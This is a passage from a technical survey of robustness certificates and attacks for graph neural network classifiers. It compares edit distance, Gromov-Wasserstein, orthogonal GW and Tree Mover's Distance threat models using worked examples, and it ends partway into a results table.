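If the model has the same symmetries as the task, this new kind of robustness is equivalent to the traditional kind. For a graph classifier, suppose f is invariant under renumbering and robust to every A′ within ε edge changes. Any graph within edit distance ε has an adjacency matrix PA′Pᵀ for one of these A′. Invariance gives f(PA′Pᵀ) = f(A′), and traditional robustness gives f(A′) = f(A). Conversely, robustness under edit distance includes the case P = I, which is traditional robustness. When outputs transform with the input, the same argument works because g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′)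 = f(x′).

For example, changing at most one edge of a four-node path gives seven adjacency matrices, including the original. They describe five different graphs: the path, a three-node path plus an isolated node, two separate edges, a triangle with a fourth node attached, and a four-node cycle. Numbering the nodes of these five graphs in every possible way gives 42 of the 64 adjacency matrices on four nodes. If an invariant classifier gives the same class to the seven matrices, it gives that class to all 42.

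An attacker gains nothing from the other 35, because if one of them fools an invariant classifier, so does a renumbered copy among the seven. Using edit distance therefore enlarges the set of inputs that a result for such a classifier covers, but does not change the robustness radius. Published certificates for invariant classifiers already hold under edit distance, and an attack limited to three edge changes stays within edit distance 3.

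Schuchardt and colleagues give an example from point clouds. An existing verifier proves that PointNet, a network that disregards the order of the points, withstands perturbations with an average size of 0.959. The shape of an object does not depend on that order either, so 0.959 is also a valid radius for the distance after the best matching of points, with no change to the verifier. This reinterpretation of existing guarantees is useful, but it does not make any model more robust.

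A model that depends on the numbering behaves differently. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to a score for each of the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and subtracts 1 for each of the edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. It returns "harmless" if the score is positive and "toxic" otherwise. The original path scores 3, and each edge change lowers the score by at most 1, so the prediction survives any two changes. But if nodes 2 and 3 swap numbers, the score drops to −1 and the classifier returns "toxic" for the same path. The classifier is therefore robust to two edge changes but not robust under edit distance, even at radius 0.

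For such a model, a successful traditional attack still disproves robustness under edit distance, since the attacker can leave the numbering unchanged, but a traditional certificate does not prove robustness under edit distance. Models that start with the right symmetries can have the same problem, because some methods for making a model certifiable add random noise, which can break those symmetries if it isn't chosen to preserve them.

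### Adding node features

Edit distance in its simplest form covers only edges. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, use a weighted form of the distance with features mentioned earlier:

d(G, G′) = min over P of ( α‖A − PA′Pᵀ‖ + β‖X − PX′‖ ).

The same renumbering must align both the edges and the features. A matching that aligns all the bonds of two molecules may therefore give a larger distance than another matching if it pairs carbon atoms with oxygen atoms. The user must choose the weights α and β, which determine how much a change in structure counts relative to a change in features.

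Abbahaddou and colleagues write that this distance agrees with edit distance when nodes have no features, but that depends on the norm. They use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, which does not count edges. If an attacker flips node pairs that share no nodes, the difference matrix has norm 1, whether the attacker flips one pair or eight. Flipping four pairs that all share one node gives norm 2. In general, if k is the largest number of flips involving any single node, the norm lies between √k and k.

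A limit on this norm therefore works more like a local budget. In a 17-node graph, radius 1 allows eight scattered changes but not two at the same node. With α = 1, the distance between the cycle and the triangles is 2 instead of 4. The four edits above give a difference matrix with norm 2, and comparing the eigenvalues of the two adjacency matrices shows that no renumbering gives a smaller norm.

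The statement would be nearly true with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Limmer and Kriege show that the square of this distance is exactly twice the edit distance, so both distances would rank perturbations in the same order.

### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues use this distance to define expected robustness. The vulnerability of f is the probability that its outputs on two random graphs differ by more than a threshold σ, where the first graph is drawn from the data and the second from the graphs within distance ε of the first. The function f has expected robustness at level γ if this probability is at most γ. They estimate the probability by drawing many such pairs and counting how often the outputs differ by more than σ. The estimate does not depend on a particular attack and works for any architecture. In their experiments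 on features, they keep the edges and numbering fixed and sample only the features.

The equivalence between edge counts and edit distance does not extend to this average. Suppose an invariant classifier is correct on the four-node path and on every graph within one edge change of it, except the graph made of two separate edges. That graph accounts for one of the seven matrices within one edge change, so the vulnerability is 14%. It accounts for three of the 42 matrices within edit distance 1, which gives 7%. Drawing from the five graphs without regard to numbering gives 20%. In the worst case, the classifier is not robust under any of the three perturbation sets. An expected robustness figure therefore means little without a description of the sampling method.

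Abbahaddou and colleagues also present a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. Their proof relies on the fact that a random perturbation is no more likely to both fall in a subset of especially damaging perturbations and change the output than it is to change the output at all. This inequality is correct, but it still allows a model to be robust on average and not in the worst case.

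Their bounds are stronger than the lemma suggests. For perturbed features in a graph convolutional network, they first show that no perturbation within ε can change the output by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the weights and the graph. They then use Markov's inequality to convert this bound into a probability. The first bound is already a worst-case guarantee whenever that amount is below σ.

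The corresponding bound for changed edges is loose. For a network with L layers whose weight matrices all have norm 1, it is

γ = ‖X‖ · ε · (1 + L) / σ.

For a molecule of 17 atoms of the same element, each with a single feature equal to 1, ‖X‖ = √17, or about 4.1. With two layers and σ = 0.5, γ is about 25ε. A bound on a probability is informative only below 1, which here requires ε below 0.04. The proof measures ε on the normalised adjacency matrix, where each edge's weight depends on the degrees of its two nodes. If no atom has more than four bonds, deleting one bond changes an entry of this matrix by at least 0.2, so the bound gives no information about the loss of even a single bond.

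The analysis did lead to a practical defence. Because the bounds grow with the norms of the weight matrices, Abbahaddou and colleagues keep these matrices close to orthonormal during training, which holds their norms near 1. In node classification on the citation network Cora, their model reached 71.1% accuracy under a gradient-based attack on the features, compared with 54.1% for a standard graph convolutional network. Against attacks on the edges, it did best in 8 of 12 comparisons. On PubMed, a larger citation network, it reached 71.8% under Metattack, compared with 84.8% for a defence that prunes suspicious edges. These figures measure accuracy under particular attacks, not expected robustness.

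A later paper, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025), returns to the worst case. It keeps the same perturbation set, with α = β = 1, but takes the largest output change in that set for each input and averages only over the inputs. For an invariant model, this quantity is the same whether or not the set includes renumbered copies, so the sampling problem disappears. However, the simple estimate no longer works, because finding the largest change requires searching for the best attack.

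### The cost of computing edit distance

Edit distance has a reputation for being impractical because computing it is NP-hard, even when one of the graphs is a cycle. Let H be a graph with n nodes and m ≥ n edges, and let C be a cycle on n nodes. H has m − n more edges than C, so the edit distance between them is at least m − n. It equals m − n exactly when C can be turned into H by only inserting edges, that is, when H contains a cycle that visits every node once. Deciding whether a graph contains such a cycle is NP-complete, so no known algorithm computes edit distance efficiently in all cases.

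Limmer and Kriege show that the problem remains NP-hard even when both graphs are trees. If edges have different types, such as single and double bonds, it is NP-hard even for two paths.

Graph edit distance is also hard to approximate. According to *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019), no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the true distance in relative terms unless P = NP. Bülte and colleagues add that a polynomial-time algorithm with any finite error ratio would solve the graph isomorphism problem, because it would have to return 0 for isomorphic graphs and a positive number for all others. No polynomial-time algorithm for that problem is known.

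For small graphs, exact graph edit distance is easier to compute than the theory suggests. Trying every matching of two 17-node graphs would take 17!, or about 356 trillion, renumberings. Bülte and colleagues give an exact algorithm that needs roughly 4ⁿ steps if removing a few nodes splits one of the graphs into parts of balanced size, as with planar graphs. For 17 nodes, that is about 17 billion steps, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. They also report that the best integer programming methods solve benchmark pairs with up to 100 nodes exactly, so computing the exact distance between two ordinary drug molecules is feasible.

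Edit distance is hard to compute because it requires finding the best matching between two graphs with unrelated numberings. Robustness tests of invariant classifiers avoid this problem. An attacker who edits G knows which node is which, so counting the edits is enough. A certificate covers all matrices within ε changes of G's matrix under G's numbering, and the equivalence extends it to every other numbering. Schuchardt and colleagues see this simplification as a strong argument for models that share the symmetries of their task, and they use the equivalence to certify robustness even under edit distances that weight insertions and deletions differently.

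Proving traditional robustness can still take exponential time, despite the equivalence. The equivalence also doesn't help to decide whether a certificate applies to a given graph. Suppose a certificate guarantees the prediction for a molecule within edit distance 3. To find out whether the guarantee covers a similar molecule from another database, we have to compute the edit distance between the two, although running the classifier on the new molecule would be quicker.

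Researchers who need the distance itself often relax the matching by letting a node split its weight among several partners, as in optimal transport, instead of pairing it with exactly one. If the cost function stays the same, allowing more matchings can only lower the minimum cost, so the perturbation set can only grow. A certificate for the larger set is also valid for the original one, but it may understate the model's robustness.

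Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, write that optimal transport finds the best renumbering for their distance that includes node features. Standard optimal transport cannot do this in general, because it scores each matched pair of nodes separately. That suits features, but whether an edge is preserved depends on how both of its end nodes are matched. A transport distance that respects edges therefore has to compare pairs of nodes in one graph with pairs in the other.

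## Gromov-Wasserstein distances as a limit on the attacker

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) discrepancy is a transport distance that takes edges into account. It checks whether nodes that are close together in one graph have partners that are close together in the other. Let C_ij be the distance between nodes i and j inside the first graph, and D_pq the distance between nodes p and q inside the second. The usual choice is the shortest-path distance, the number of edges on the shortest route. If both graphs have n nodes of weight 1/n, then

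GW(C, D) = min over P of Σ (C_ij − D_pq)² · P_ip · P_jq, summed over all i, j, p and q.

The matrix P is a soft matching, where P_ip is the weight that node i sends to node p. Its entries are nonnegative, and every row and column sums to 1/n. A term is large if i and j are far apart but their partners p and q are close, or the other way round. The formula never compares node i with node p directly, so the graphs do not need a common numbering.

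Graph edit distance gives an upper bound on the discrepancy when the inner distance is 0 for two joined nodes and 1 for two nodes without an edge. Under a one-to-one matching, each pair of nodes that has an edge in only one of the graphs then adds 2/n² to the total, so GW is at most 2/n² times the edit distance. For the six-node cycle and the two triangles, this bound is 2 · 4/36, or about 0.22. Splitting a node's weight among several partners can lower the total further for some graphs.

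### Why GW is hard to compute

In ordinary optimal transport, the cost is linear in P, so a linear program finds the minimum. The GW cost multiplies entries of P together. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) shows that minimizing it is a non-convex problem for every pair of inputs, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum.

Non-convexity alone does not prove that a problem is hard. Many papers described GW as NP-hard, but Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) gave the first formal proof only in October 2026, in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*. Their proof applies even to two simple graphs with the same number of nodes, equal weights and shortest-path distances. A month later, Soh (2026) gave a shorter proof for the squared version above, in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization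 over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*. Soh's proof relies on the hardness of deciding whether a graph contains a cycle through every node, which also makes edit distance hard.

Standard solvers improve a matching step by step until no small change helps, and the value they return is an upper bound on the true discrepancy. An upper bound is good enough for an attacker, because if it is within the budget, the true discrepancy is too. A certificate needs a lower bound, because an overestimate could exclude graphs that the attacker is allowed to use.

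### Orthogonal matrices instead of soft matchings

Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, developed an attack and a certificate for a limit of this type. They objected that existing threat models counted edges and ignored isomorphism. Their limit uses a variant of GW that they had proposed in *Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Discrepancy with Efficient Lower Bound* (2022).

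Multiply P by n, so that its rows and columns sum to 1. Such a matrix is a one-to-one matching exactly when its entries are non-negative and it is orthogonal, meaning that PᵀP is the identity matrix. GW keeps the first condition and drops the second. The orthogonal discrepancy (OGW) does the opposite:

OGW(C, D) = (1/n²) · ( ‖C‖² + ‖D‖² − 2 · max over P of tr(C P D Pᵀ) )

Here ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and P ranges over all orthogonal matrices whose rows and columns each sum to 1. P can have negative entries, so it no longer describes weight moving between nodes.

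OGW is also hard to compute exactly, but it has a good lower bound. The same unknown orthogonal matrix appears in a quadratic term and a linear term of the maximisation. Letting each term have its own matrix gives this bound, and standard matrix decompositions then solve both terms exactly in about n³ steps. For pairs of molecules from the MUTAG dataset, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was typically about 0.1. The best earlier lower bound for GW needs about n⁵ steps and left a gap of about 1.

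OGW is zero for isomorphic graphs, but it can also be zero for non-isomorphic ones. For example, it is zero between the 4 × 4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which both have 16 nodes with six neighbours each, because their matrices have the same eigenvalues. The ordinary GW distance is zero only for isomorphic graphs, a property that *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space* (2026) cites as a reason to use it for graph classification.

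### Resistance distance instead of shortest paths

Shortest-path distances have no simple formula in terms of the adjacency matrix, which makes them awkward for a certificate. Jin and colleagues use resistance distance instead. If every edge is a one-ohm resistor, this is the electrical resistance between two nodes. Let L be the Laplacian matrix, which has the node degrees on its diagonal and −1 for each edge, and let L† be its pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that L lacks. Then

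C_ij = L†_ii + L†_jj − 2L†_ij.

For a triangle, the diagonal entries of L† are 2/9 and the off-diagonal entries are −1/9. The resistance between any two nodes is therefore 2/9 + 2/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. This matches the electrical calculation, in which a direct one-ohm edge runs in parallel with a two-ohm route through the third node.

In the six-node cycle, nodes that are one, two and three steps apart have resistances of 5/6, 4/3 and 3/2. Deleting one edge leaves a path, where the resistance equals the number of steps, so the resistance between the two ends of the deleted edge rises from 5/6 to 5. The OGW discrepancy between the cycle and this path is 2.12. Inserting an edge between two opposite nodes of the cycle lowers their resistance from 3/2 to 3/5, and the discrepancy from the original cycle is only 0.08. Both changes count as one edit under an edge budget, but only the insertion is within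 a transport budget of 1.

Soft matching does not lower GW when the inner distances are resistance distances. By Soh's argument, if the inner distances are squared Euclidean distances, some one-to-one matching is as good as the best soft one. Resistance distances are squared Euclidean distances, because the formula gives each one as the squared length of the difference between two vectors. GW is then the average squared difference between two resistance matrices after the best renumbering, so it is an action-induced distance in the sense of the previous section. OGW is never larger than GW, because it minimises over a larger set of matrices that includes all renumberings. A certificate for an OGW budget therefore also holds for the same GW budget.

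### Does resistance distance capture what matters?

To justify the switch, Jin and colleagues compared the two inner distances in a support vector machine, a classifier that here used exp(−γ · discrepancy) as the similarity between graphs. They trained it on 75% of each of four molecule datasets and tested it on the rest. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | GW, shortest path | GW, resistance | OGW, shortest path | OGW, resistance |
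|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 67.5 | 72.1 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| PTC-MR | 56.1 | 56.4 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| BZR | 78.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| COX2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

Resistance distance did at least as well as shortest-path distance on every dataset, but the evidence is weak. On BZR and COX2, a classifier that always chose the more common class would score about the same. On PTC-MR, both standard graph kernels in the comparison did better, with 61.3%. The gain is larger only on MUTAG, at about four points, but the reported spread there is as high as 5.6 points. Accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. In the paper that introduced OGW, GW with shortest paths reached 85.1% on MUTAG under ten-fold cross-validation, well above every MUTAG figure in the table.

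These accuracies also show only that graphs of the same class tend to be near each other, whereas a threat model requires that a small perturbation leave the class unchanged.

### A limit on top of the edge budgets

The transport limit does not replace the edge budgets. The attacker may substitute a graph only if it satisfies three conditions:

- the number of changed edges is within the global budget;
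- the changes at each node are within the local budget;
- the OGW discrepancy from the original graph is at most the transport budget.

The third condition can only remove graphs from the perturbation set. Any certificate for the edge budgets alone therefore remains valid, and any attack that succeeds under all three conditions also succeeds under the edge budgets alone.

This only partly addresses the objection about isomorphism. A renumbered copy of a molecule has zero discrepancy, but it is still outside the set if its matrix differs from the original in too many entries. A set defined by graph edit distance would include the copy, although an invariant classifier gives both versions the same output anyway. In practice, the transport limit excludes edits that greatly change the resistances between nodes.

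### The attack

The attack looks for a graph on which the margin of the true class is negative. Instead of enforcing the transport limit directly, Jin and colleagues add a penalty to the margin and minimise

margin + λ · (upper bound on OGW).

For a fixed λ, the algorithm tries flipping every pair of nodes that the local budget allows and makes the flip with the lowest total. It repeats this once for each edge in the global budget. In a 17-node molecule, each round has at most 136 candidates.

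The algorithm then adjusts λ, starting at 1. It doubles λ while the resulting graph exceeds the transport budget, or halves it while the graph stays within the budget. Once it has one value that is too small and one that is large enough, it repeatedly tests the midpoint until the two differ by at most 0.01. The attack succeeds if the final graph has a negative margin. Greedy search can miss combinations of flips that work only together.

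### The certificate

A certificate needs a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. Solvers can reliably find the global minimum of a convex problem, so Jin and colleagues replace each part of the problem with a convex version that cannot raise the minimum. They let edges change by fractional amounts and take a convex lower bound on the margin from an earlier certificate for edge budgets, *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (2020).

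The lower bound on OGW is not convex in the distance matrix C, so Fenchel biconjugation is used to derive a convex function Ω that lies below OGW. In its exact form, biconjugation gives the highest convex function below a given one by taking the maximum, at each point, of all the planes that lie under its graph. Since Ω never exceeds OGW, the condition Ω ≤ δ admits every graph with OGW ≤ δ, and possibly others.

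The remaining obstacle is that resistance distance involves a matrix inverse. Write Φ for the Laplacian of the perturbed graph plus 1/n in every entry, and Z for −Φ⁻¹, which determines all the resistances. For single numbers, the equation z = −1/φ can be turned into an inequality. With t = −zφ, the expression t − 1 − log t is zero at t = 1 and positive everywhere else, so requiring it to be at most zero forces t = 1. The matrix version is

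−tr(ZΦ) − n − log det(−Z) − log det Φ ≤ 0.

The two logarithmic terms, with their minus signs, are convex. Only the first term contains a product of the unknown matrices Z and Φ, and Jin and colleagues replace it with a lower bound that is linear in Z. The new inequality is easier to satisfy, so the relaxed set still contains every permitted graph. If the lowest margin over this set is positive, the prediction is certified.

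However, this last step gives up most of the effect of the transport limit, as the six-node cycle shows. Let Φ describe the path left after deleting one edge, but let Z still describe the original cycle. This Z has zero transport cost, because it gives the original resistances. If the attacker may delete any edge, the linear bound on the first term is just 1, and the left side of the inequality becomes

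1 − 6 + log 36 − log 6 ≈ −3.2.

The mismatched pair satisfies the inequality, so the path stays in the relaxed set under every transport budget, although its true discrepancy is 2.12. The same substitution works whenever the attacker only inserts edges, and for every connected graph that the edge budgets allow in molecules of MUTAG's size. The certificate is still valid, but the transport limit hardly helps it certify more graphs.

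### Results on MUTAG

MUTAG contains 188 molecules with an average of 17.5 atoms and 19 bonds, divided into two classes by whether they cause mutations in a particular bacterium. Jin and colleagues used 30% for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. The classifier was a graph convolutional network with one linear layer of 64 units, followed by an average over the nodes. During training, they penalised small margins under the worst perturbation that changed at most ten edges in total and at most one per node.

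They then ran the attack and the certificate with global budgets of up to 10, a local budget of 1, and transport budgets of 1 and 10. The share of graphs they could neither attack nor certify grew with the global budget but stayed below 20%. For a 17-node molecule, raising the global budget above 8 has no effect, because the local budget already limits the attacker to eight flips.

Raising the transport budget from 1 to 10 let the attack succeed on more graphs, as expected, and fewer graphs received certificates. The drop in certificates is harder to explain, because the relaxed set barely depends on the budget. It may be due more to the numerical optimisation than to the budget itself.

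Over five runs, the robust model correctly classified an average of 67.4% of MUTAG test graphs, compared with 69.5% for the same network without robust training and 65.0% for a network that ignored the edges. Always choosing the more common class gives about 66.5% on the whole dataset. Two other, more elaborate graph networks reached 77.8% and 82.6%. A model that gains so little from the graph structure is easier to certify against changes to that structure, so the small undecided share is weak evidence about more accurate classifiers.

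### More edge changes can use less of the transport budget

Jin and colleagues followed one MUTAG molecule through the attack and found that the transport cost did not rise steadily with the number of changed edges. The same was true when they changed another molecule at random 20 times for each budget from 1 to 10. Further changes can lower the transport cost by restoring the graph's original structure. For example, deleting one edge from the cycle gives a transport cost of 2.12, but two deletions and two insertions can produce a renumbered copy of the cycle, with a transport cost of zero.

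Jin and colleagues also compared every pair of 12-node molecules in MUTAG. One pair differed in ten edges and had an Ω of 0.00, while another differed in only three edges and had an Ω of 2.93. Jin and colleagues describe the pairs with an Ω of zero as isomorphic, but a zero doesn't prove this, because Ω is only a lower bound on OGW, and even OGW can be zero for non-isomorphic graphs. The computed values are also approximate, since two molecules with identical adjacency matrices have different values, 1.71 and 2.85, when compared with the same third molecule.

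A transport budget is difficult to interpret because the edits it allows depend on the graph. Deleting one edge uses 2.12 of the budget in a six-node cycle but 8.83 in a 12-node cycle. An edge budget of three, by contrast, allows up to three edge changes in any graph. Jin and colleagues used transport budgets of 0.1 and 1 for PTC-MR, 1 and 10 for MUTAG, and 10 and 100 for BZR and COX2.

### Disconnected graphs and other limits

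Two nodes with no route between them have infinite resistance, so an edit that disconnects the graph has infinite transport cost, and the attack never makes it. The two triangles are therefore outside the perturbation set of the six-node cycle under every finite transport budget, even though four edge changes are enough to produce them. In a molecule, deleting any bond outside a ring also disconnects the graph, unless the attacker has already inserted another connection. These deletions are among the simplest edits and could easily arise from errors in the data, but a certificate for this threat model need not cover them.

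The paper that introduced OGW suggests assigning a large finite distance to nodes in disconnected parts of a graph. An attacker with a large enough budget could then reach the triangles, but their discrepancy from the cycle would depend on the value chosen for that distance. The 0/1 inner distance used at the start of this section is defined for every pair of nodes, so it avoids this problem, but it records only whether two nodes are joined by an edge.

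The method also assumes a fixed set of nodes, so it does not cover node injection. OGW can compare graphs of different sizes, but the attack only changes edges, and the certificate only covers edge changes. The reported certificates are for one linear convolution layer and for molecules with at most 64 atoms. The transport part of the method does not depend on the classifier, but a deeper network would need a new convex bound on its margin.

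Later robustness research does not seem to have adopted this threat model. In 2025, Lu and colleagues verified graph classifiers with up to four message-passing layers, but under global and local edge budgets of at most five. Gosch and colleagues also counted edges in their 2026 certificate against poisoning. Researchers have also used optimal transport to compare the trees of neighbours from which a message-passing network computes its node vectors.

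## Tree Mover's Distance and the stability of message passing

Chuang and Jegelka (2022) introduce the Tree Mover's Distance, which compares graphs by the trees of neighbours that a message-passing network uses. The distance is small when the nodes of one graph can be paired with nodes in the other that have similar surroundings. They use it to bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes.

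### From computation trees to a distance between graphs

The computation tree of a node v shows which nodes send information to v and by what route. At depth 1 the tree is v alone. Each further level adds copies of all of a leaf's neighbours in the graph as its children, including a copy of its parent, and does this for every leaf. In a path a–b–c, the depth-3 tree of a has a at the root, b below it, and both a and c below b. A network with L layers uses trees of depth L + 1.

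A graph with n nodes has n trees of any given depth. To compare two graphs, Chuang and Jegelka match the trees of one with the trees of the other as cheaply as possible. If one graph has fewer trees, they pad its collection with blank trees, each a single node whose features are all zero. The cost of matching two trees T and T′ is their tree distance:

TD(T, T′) = ‖x − x′‖ + w(k) · OT(S, S′)

Here x and x′ are the features of the two roots, S and S′ are the collections of subtrees hanging from them, k is the depth of the deeper tree, and w(k) is a positive weight. OT is the lowest total cost of pairing the subtrees one to one, again after padding with blanks, and the cost of each pair is its own tree distance. The recursion stops at depth 1, where only the root features are left. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) applies the same matching to whole graphs:

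TMD(G, G′) = OT(trees of G, trees of G′)

The total is a sum over matched pairs of trees, so splitting a tree's weight among several other trees cannot lower it. A linear program can therefore find the exact minimum, which is not the case for the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

### A triangle and a three-node path

Deleting one edge from a triangle leaves a three-node path. If every node has feature 1 and all weights are 1, the depth-1 trees in both graphs are identical single nodes, so the Tree Mover's Distance between the two graphs is 0 at that depth.

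At depth 2, the tree of every node in the triangle is a root with two children. The middle node of the path has the same tree, but in the trees of the two end nodes, the root has only one child. Matching each missing child with a blank adds 1 to the distance, so the distance is 2.

At depth 3, the root of a triangle's tree has two children, and each of them has two children. The tree of an end node of the path lacks one of these three-node subtrees. With these features and weights, the distance from a tree to a blank is its number of nodes, so each end node adds 3 to the distance. In the middle node's tree, the root has both children, but each has one child instead of two, which adds 2. The total distance is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

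The Tree Mover's Distance between the six-node cycle and the two triangles is zero at every depth. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all their computation trees of a given depth are identical, with two children for each node above the last level. Every way of matching the six trees in one graph to the six in the other therefore gives a total distance of zero. The edit distance between the two graphs, however, is 4.

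TMD ranks single edits differently from the resistance-based discrepancy of the previous section. At depth 3, deleting an edge from the six-node cycle gives a TMD of 8 from the original graph, and inserting an edge between two opposite nodes gives 12, whereas the resistance-based discrepancy is much smaller for the insertion than for the deletion. Deleting an edge from a 12-node cycle still gives a TMD of 8, because only trees near the edge change, but the resistance-based discrepancy for a deletion grows with the cycle.

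Chuang and Jegelka prove that TMD is a pseudometric, and that the TMD between two graphs is positive at depth L + 1 whenever the 1-WL test separates them in round L. The second result requires that no node has an all-zero feature vector. An isolated node with such features would be indistinguishable from padding, so an attacker could add any number of them without increasing the distance.

### Computing the distance

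Computation trees grow exponentially with depth. If every node has four neighbours, a depth-6 tree has 1,365 nodes. Dynamic programming computes the distance without building the trees. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pair of nodes, one from each graph. It first fills the table with the differences between the nodes' features. To go from depth k − 1 to depth k, it solves a small matching problem for each pair, using the entries of the previous table as distances. After the last level, it solves one larger matching problem to pair up the nodes of the two graphs.

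For two 17-atom molecules, the table has 289 entries, and each matching problem involves only a few neighbours. Chuang and Jegelka's running-time formula includes n small problems per level, but comparing every node in one graph with every node in the other requires n². The running time is still polynomial, whereas computing edit distance or Gromov-Wasserstein distance is NP-hard. In their tests, one comparison took 0.34 seconds on NCI1 molecules, which average 30 nodes, and 32 seconds on DD graphs, which average 284.

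### How far can the output move?

The main theorem concerns the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed to match the 1-WL test. In the version used here, layer l computes

zₗ(v) = φₗ( zₗ₋₁(v) + ε · Σ zₗ₋₁(u) ), summed over the neighbours u of v,

where φₗ is a small neural network and ε is a fixed weight. After L layers, the readout adds up all node vectors and applies a last function φ_{L+1}, which gives a score h(G). The sign of the score decides between two classes. If Kₗ is the Lipschitz constant of φₗ, then

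|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · K_{L+1} · TMD(G, G′),

with trees of depth L + 1 and particular depth weights.

The proof works backwards from the readout. The difference between two sums of node vectors is at most the total difference over any one-to-one matching of the nodes, where leftover nodes are matched with zero vectors. For each matched pair, the last layer multiplies the difference between its inputs by at most K_L. Those inputs are the node's own previous vector and a sum over its neighbours, and a second matching bounds the difference between the two neighbour sums. Repeating this down to the original features produces the nested matching problem that defines TMD, and choosing the matching with the smallest total difference each time gives the bound.

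The depth weights come from Pascal's triangle. In each layer, information either stays at its node or moves along one edge. To arrive from k steps away after L layers, it must move in exactly k of them, which can happen in "L choose k" ways. With four layers, the levels of the tree therefore count 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 times, starting at the root. Each weight w is the ratio of a level's count to the count of the level above it, multiplied by ε, so the weights run from 4ε just below the root to ε/4 at the bottom.

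With two layers and ε = 1, the levels have weights 1, 2 and 1, and the distance between the triangle and the path becomes 10 instead of 8. The simplest such network, in which every φ returns its input unchanged, outputs 27 for the triangle and 17 for the path. The difference is exactly 10, so this network attains the bound. For this network, a triangle would need a score above 10 before the theorem could guarantee that deleting an edge preserves the score's sign.

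The padding step, however, works only if every φ maps zero to zero. Chuang and Jegelka do not state this condition, and layers with bias terms usually violate it. If the first layer of the same network adds 100 to its input, its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the outputs become 927 and 717, which differ by 210, although the theorem allows a difference of only 10. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) proves a weaker result that covers biases. If the graphs have bounded size and their features stay in a bounded region away from the blank value, sum-based networks have some finite Lipschitz constant under TMD, though not necessarily the product of the layer constants.

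Chuang and Jegelka also give a version for networks that average, which divides each matching cost by the number of pairs. Padding causes trouble here too, because it changes the averages. For example, suppose one graph consists of two separate edges whose four nodes all have feature 3, and another is a four-node cycle with features 1, 1, 2 and 2 in order. A one-layer network that adds each node's feature to the mean of its neighbours' features, then averages over the nodes, returns 6 for the first graph and 3 for the second. These outputs differ by 3, but the modified distance between the graphs is only 2.5. Treating each neighbourhood as a distribution with total weight 1, without padding, would repair the step for graphs without isolated nodes.

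### The cost of an edit depends on where it is

Chuang and Jegelka bound the distance a single edit can produce. Let D be the depth of the trees, and let nₗ(v) be the number of nodes on level l of v's computation tree. This equals the number of walks of l − 1 steps that start at v, so it is also the number of times v appears on level l across all the trees of the graph. Let λₗ be the product of the depth weights down to level l, and let sₖ(v) be the tree distance from v's depth-k tree to a blank tree.

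- Changing the features of v from x to x′ costs at most Σ λₗ · nₗ(v) · ‖x − x′‖, summed over l = 1, …, D.
- Deleting v costs at most Σ λₗ · nₗ(v) · s_{D−l+1}(v), over the same levels.
- Deleting the edge u–v costs at most Σ λₗ₊₁ · ( nₗ(v) · s_{D−l}(u) + nₗ(u) · s_{D−l}(v) ), summed over l = 1, …, D − 1.

Insertions obey the same bounds, since they are deletions seen from the other graph.

All three bounds grow with the number of walks through the edited part of the graph. Suppose a central atom has four neighbours, each connected only to it. With the weights for two layers, changing the central atom's feature by 1 gives a distance of up to 1 + 2 · 4 + 4 = 13, while the same change at an outer atom gives up to 1 + 2 · 1 + 4 = 7. The simple summing network's output changes by exactly these amounts. If every node has d neighbours and all features and weights are 1, the edge bound at depth 3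 is 4d + 2, which rises from 10 to 18 as d goes from 2 to 4.

The edge bound can exceed the true distance because it counts some losses twice. For the triangle, the bound is 10 and the true distance is 8. Deleting the edge u–v removes the whole branch below v from u's tree, including the copy of u at the bottom, but the sum counts this copy again.

Whether edits near well-connected nodes affect a network more than other edits depends on how the network aggregates messages. GIN adds messages up, but a graph convolutional network scales them down by degree, which is why the noise score of Fang and colleagues treats links between well-connected nodes as less disruptive. The appropriate distance also depends on the aggregation. For networks that take the maximum over neighbours, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) replaces transport with the Hausdorff distance, which is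 the largest distance from an item in either collection to the nearest item in the other. Repeating an item does not change this distance, just as it does not change a maximum.

Other papers use optimal-transport distances in different settings. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) proves a Lipschitz bound for a tree distance that weights each level separately and is suited to predictions about nodes and links. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) gives a Lipschitz bound for a related transport distance that also applies to the limits of growing graphs. Stability results for spectral networks use operator norms to measure changes instead.

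### Experiments with TMD

Chuang and Jegelka first tested whether graphs of the same class are close under TMD. They put TMD into the same kind of support vector machine that Jin and colleagues used, trained it on 90% of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the GIN figures taken from earlier papers.

| Dataset | TMD, depth 1 | TMD, depth 4 | GIN |
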